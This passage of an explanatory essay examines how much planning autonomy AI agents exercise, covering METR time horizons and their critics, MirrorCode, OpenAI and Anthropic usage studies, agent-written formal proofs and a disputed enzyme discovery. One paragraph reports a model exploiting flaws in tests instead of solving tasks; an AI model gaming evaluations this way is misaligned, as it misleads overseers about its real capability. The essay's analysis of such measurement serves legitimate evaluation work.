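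METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who needs longer than somebody familiar with the project. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models had poor visual perception.

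For planning autonomy, the most important limit is that METR supplies the goal. The tasks are well specified, and a program can check the result. The designers also choose the tools. Agents make the other five of the seven decisions, as in the bug-fixing example, and they made the same five when horizons were a few minutes long. A longer horizon shows that agents make those five well enough to finish longer tasks, but not that they now make either of the other two.

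As of late 2025, none of METR's tasks involved a conversation with a person, so they tested an agent's decision about when to stop but not about when to ask. According to a reply written for METR, this makes very long horizons hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with none.

A time horizon measured at 50% success also doesn't show which jobs to delegate, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

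### Criticisms and METR's replies

Estimates of agents' time horizons are very uncertain. An earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR's author says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. One reply to this concern is that the trend matters more than any one model's score. When horizons range from seconds to hours, a twofold error in one estimate barely changes the slope of the trend.

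The April 2026 blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that the intervals were too wide to tell the newest models apart. A reply from METR's side conceded that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem" and that Opus 4.6 was already beyond what the tasks could measure. The post also criticised METR for not testing agents in Claude Code or Codex, but a later correction to the post says that METR had compared those scaffolds and found no significant difference.

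Other critics think the horizons are too short. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR's human times come only from people who finished the task. If three people fail a task and a fourth finishes it in two hours, METR records two hours. METR's author agrees that counting failures would lengthen the task times, but says people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any version of the analysis, which supports METR's claim that the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates.

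METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

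The formula can also lower an agent's 80% horizon when the agent gets better at very long tasks, even if it does no worse on short ones. This can happen because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so improvement on very long tasks flattens the whole curve. METR's author would prefer a more flexible curve but says that fitting one needs more tasks.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. The model did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Cheating also takes planning, but towards a subgoal that the task's designers had ruled out.

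Possibly the most serious objection is that AI companies can train models on any task that a program can score. METR's author accepts that this makes it hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well agents do real work. METR has since drawn on other kinds of evidence. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task about training a small language model quickly.

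### Programming tasks that take people weeks

METR also funded and helped develop MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to language interpreters.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. On another of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600.

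The human times are estimates, and the range for gotree includes both half a month and four months. The models may also have seen the original programs, which are open source, in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have helped.

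MirrorCode also had clear limits when The Decoder covered it. Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

In a rebuilding task, the agent decides how to divide up a large program, which parts to write first and how to find its own errors. But the goal is more completely specified than in almost any real project, because the agent has to reproduce what an existing program, such as gotree, already does.

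### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects, but that result predates current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

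A client's brief leaves more for the agent to decide than a hidden test suite does, although the client still chooses the project. The index is therefore a better test of whether an agent can work out what somebody wants.

Epoch AI tried the same idea on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch AI graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee. These results are compatible because a piece of work can satisfy two-thirds of the criteria and still be unusable.

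### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September edition, OpenAI used an automated classifier to decide whether an agent had succeeded, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. It updated its method for the November figures. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not be the only reason for the rise.

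Success varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

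These results look poor compared with a time horizon of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. An extrapolation of METR's measure gives 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

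OpenAI's percentages roughly agree with Naam's estimate. If we use the middle of each band (2.8 and 5.7 hours) to represent the whole band, METR's formula gives β ≈ 0.46, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two data points are too few for a precise estimate.

The comparison at 80% is harsh, however, because researchers sometimes delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam also considers. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have an 80% horizon of zero. Researchers may also intervene because they changed their minds, not because the agent made a mistake. These problems matter less at 50%, where the horizon at OpenAI is still only about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week.

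Much of the remaining gap probably exists because METR's tasks include things that a researcher's request doesn't, such as a complete specification and a definite test of success. People also still had to steer agents during their work, intervening at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September edition.

OpenAI's researchers also kept most of the larger decisions. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of the text its agents wrote, but this is weak evidence on its own, because choosing a research direction can take one sentence and carrying it out can take millions of tokens.

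## How much autonomy agents exercise in use

In most tests of agents on long tasks, nobody steps in while the agent works. In everyday use, people approve the agent's commands, interrupt it and answer its questions, so it may exercise less autonomy than the tests suggest it could. Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined how much independence people give its agents.

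### Two incomplete views

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. Researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of them involved programming. The API data covers many more kinds of work, but the researchers could only examine single tool calls and couldn't link them into sessions. An agent that edits files 200 times to finish one job therefore carries far more weight in the API sample than an agent that books one restaurant table.

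Claude classified each session or tool call because privacy rules barred the researchers from reading the data themselves. Claude could miss supervision that was not recorded in the data, such as a manager checking an agent's emails before they go out. The data end in early 2026, before the release of current models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Turns, approvals and interruptions

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

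Users with fewer than 50 sessions had the agent's actions all approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. The default settings at the time required approval, so some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect users discovering the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and users who never came to trust the agent may have left before their 750th session.

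The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which left a planning decision to the user. It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to ask for passwords or access (12%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. These figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

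On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. This figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes misclassified text written by a person as supervision, for example when an agent was moderating users' messages. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. People seem to supervise individual steps less on tasks that require more planning, perhaps because long tasks have too many steps to check.

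### What the autonomy score measures

Claude also scored the autonomy of each API tool call from 1 to 10. A low score meant the agent appeared to be following a person's explicit instructions, and a high score meant it appeared to be acting independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the scores in between and advises using the scores only for comparison.

The routine system checks that averaged 8.0 ran on a schedule. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6, and watching an inbox for urgent messages scored 7.5. None of these tasks requires much planning. They probably scored high because nobody was giving instructions when the agent acted, although somebody had earlier decided what it should check, how often, and whom it should alert. A programmer asking for a bug fix gives an instruction in the same conversation, which lowers the score even if the agent works out the whole repair. The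 score therefore seems to measure mainly how little the agent is supervised.

### Can models handle more autonomy than they exercise?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in use, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". One of its arguments is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models can't be the only cause. However, Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that the longest turns dipped in early 2026 and recovered with the release of Opus 4.6, which suggests that new models do matter. Steady growth could also come from product improvements or from users attempting larger projects.

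Data from Anthropic's own staff also support the conclusion. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But improvements in the models could explain both changes, so the data don't show that earlier models could have handled more autonomy than they exercised.

Anthropic also compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. But as Anthropic points out, METR's figure measures how long the work would take a human. If an agent did five hours of human work in 42 minutes, there would be no gap between the autonomy it could handle and the autonomy it exercised.

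Turn length is a weak proxy for autonomy for other reasons too. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast as normal mode. If a 45-minute turn consisted only of text generation, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes without changing a single decision. Subagents working in parallel also shorten turns, while a slow test program lengthens them. Turn length is still a popular measure because it is easy to get from logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a separate study of Claude Code records, leaves autonomy undefined and sorts agents by turn length and human involvement.

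A direct test for an overhang would give the same model the same tasks with different amounts of supervision. Equally good results with less supervision would be strong evidence of one. Usage data can't provide this comparison because people choose how much to supervise, and presumably supervise more closely when they expect problems.

### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes much closer to measuring planning autonomy. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the "planning" decisions, meaning what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the "execution" decisions, such as which files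 to change and which commands to run.

Of the seven planning decisions, Anthropic's planning category mostly covers the goal, the subgoals and when to stop, while its execution category is closest to the choice of the next action. The study therefore suggests that coding agents usually choose their own steps, while users make most, but not all, of the larger choices.

The two percentages don't combine into one score, because the result would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work into decisions. Suppose a session has ten planning decisions and ten execution decisions, and Claude makes the average share of each, 30% and 80%. Claude then makes 3 + 8 = 11 of the 20 decisions, or 55%. If the classifier splits the same execution work into 40 smaller decisions, Claude makes 3 + 32 = 35 of 50, or 70%.

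The agent also did more work between prompts when it controlled the planning. It took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. But a long chain of actions can also follow from precise instructions, which may leave the agent less to decide. Prompts from users the classifier rated as experts led to 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who tells Claude exactly which rules a program must enforce.

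Sessions with novices also reached verified success less often, at 15% compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, even among sessions of a similar kind and value. This counts somewhat against a large overhang, because the agents apparently still benefited from what knowledgeable users contributed. But the evidence is only correlational, and models from the same family rated both expertise and success. The study also excludes sessions without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and in which agents may decide the most.

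Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar daily bills of up to $23,000 for OpenAI researchers' coding agents, while OpenAI maintains that people are still central to the work. Heavy use of agents and human direction evidently can go together, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether a person or an agent made each decision.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Averages are a poor guide to the longest projects. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents formalised it by writing out every step in a language called Lean so that a program could check it. The finished version has 13 million lines.

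Anthropic describes the agents as working "largely autonomously" and limits the human mathematical input to occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng. Two of them were "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day record, adds that people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. With these two accounts, one can assign most of the seven decisions:

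| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Goal | People, in one line of Lean |
| Subgoals | The published proof supplied the main theorems, and agents divided them into about 30,000 smaller ones |
| Available actions | People, who supplied Lean, the scaffold and a shared platform |
| Assumed effects | Agents, who predicted which arguments would work, with Lean checking the proofs |
| Next action | Agents, with occasional priorities from Peng |
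| Whether to revise | Agents during the run, people when early attempts failed |
| When to stop | Mostly settled by the goal, since Lean can check whether a proof is complete |

The agents made or shared four of the seven decisions, one fewer than the coding agent that fixes a bug in an online shop, but each of the four was far larger. On the third day, for example, an agent abandoned its planned argument after another agent found a mistake in it. On the tenth, an agent replaced a statement that had turned out to be too hard with an algebraic version.

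People made their most consequential intervention before this run began. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating effectively, so the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with colleagues. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab to which Peng belongs, the platform organises a project into "missions" and tracks which theorems depend on which. The agents chose what to prove next using the dependency graph that the designers' platform provided. The 11 days appear to cover only the run on the new platform, not the time spent finding a scaffold that worked.

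The main route was also known in advance, because the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument. They also adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result is strong evidence that agents can break down and coordinate a huge project, but weak evidence that they can find the route to a goal nobody has reached.

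### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced an even larger formalisation, of the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

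The staff chose a goal with a known proof, as Anthropic's team did. The word "directed" reveals little about the other decisions, because it could describe a manager who sets one goal or one who assigns every chapter. The errors that the work exposed in the published arguments would be the most informative cases. Most were minor, but wherever a published argument failed, somebody had to find a way around the problem. If the agents did so without help, they revised the plan, which following the literature doesn't require.

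People and software also both contributed to Axiom's earlier work. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five journals had accepted human-written articles containing proofs produced by the company's technology. A journal's acceptance doesn't show who chose the problem or the approach.

### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

Decisions are harder to attribute when nobody knows the answer in advance. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains repeated stretches of DNA like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the result to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

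About 950 agents analysed DNA for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de su IA* (ABC Color, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed repeats by reading the DNA sequence directly (Constantin, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, 2026).

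Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independent Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

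Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If true, this rules out the most direct ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. But Anthropic's biologists could still have steered the search using their own knowledge of the field, so the reply doesn't resolve Mestre's suspicion about guidance.

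"High-level direction" can also include quite specific instructions. An instruction to look for interesting enzymes leaves nearly every choice to the agent. An instruction to look for reverse transcriptases with unusual neighbouring DNA is just as short but makes the discovery much more likely. Anthropic's announcement describes the lab's general aim as research in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". The agents could still have received only light direction in this project, but that aim makes it more important to know their exact instructions.

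### Records that would settle such disputes

To attribute the decisions in a project like this, an outsider would need at least four kinds of record:

- **Everything people supplied before the run.** This includes the first prompt, the system prompt, the tools, the data and any notes or guides. It would show, for example, who chose to examine reverse transcriptases.
- **Every later message from a person, with its time.** A suggestion that arrives before an agent changes direction may have caused the change, while one that arrives afterwards cannot have done so.
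- **The agents' complete logs.** These would show which options they considered and who reduced 3,500 candidates to 20.
- **All the runs, including failures.** If people started 50 searches and reported the best one, they made an important choice even if they never interrupted an agent.

Some projects already provide part of this. *Anthropic's Claude accelerates protein design* links to the initial prompt the company gave Claude. People chose the target proteins in that project. The Fermat record gives times and quotations, including a remark a human reviewer made on the sixth day. About five hours before that remark, the agents had already proved the theorem it concerned, so it can't have guided that proof. But the quotations are excerpts, most of them chosen by Claude, so they can't rule out other guidance.

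Logs show the order of events but not always their causes, so rerunning the search would provide the best additional evidence. Researchers could give the same model the same data and first prompt, remove one human instruction, and see how often the agents still find the enzyme system. They would need several runs because agents behave differently each time. They would also need the original version of the model, since a newer version's training data might include the discovery.
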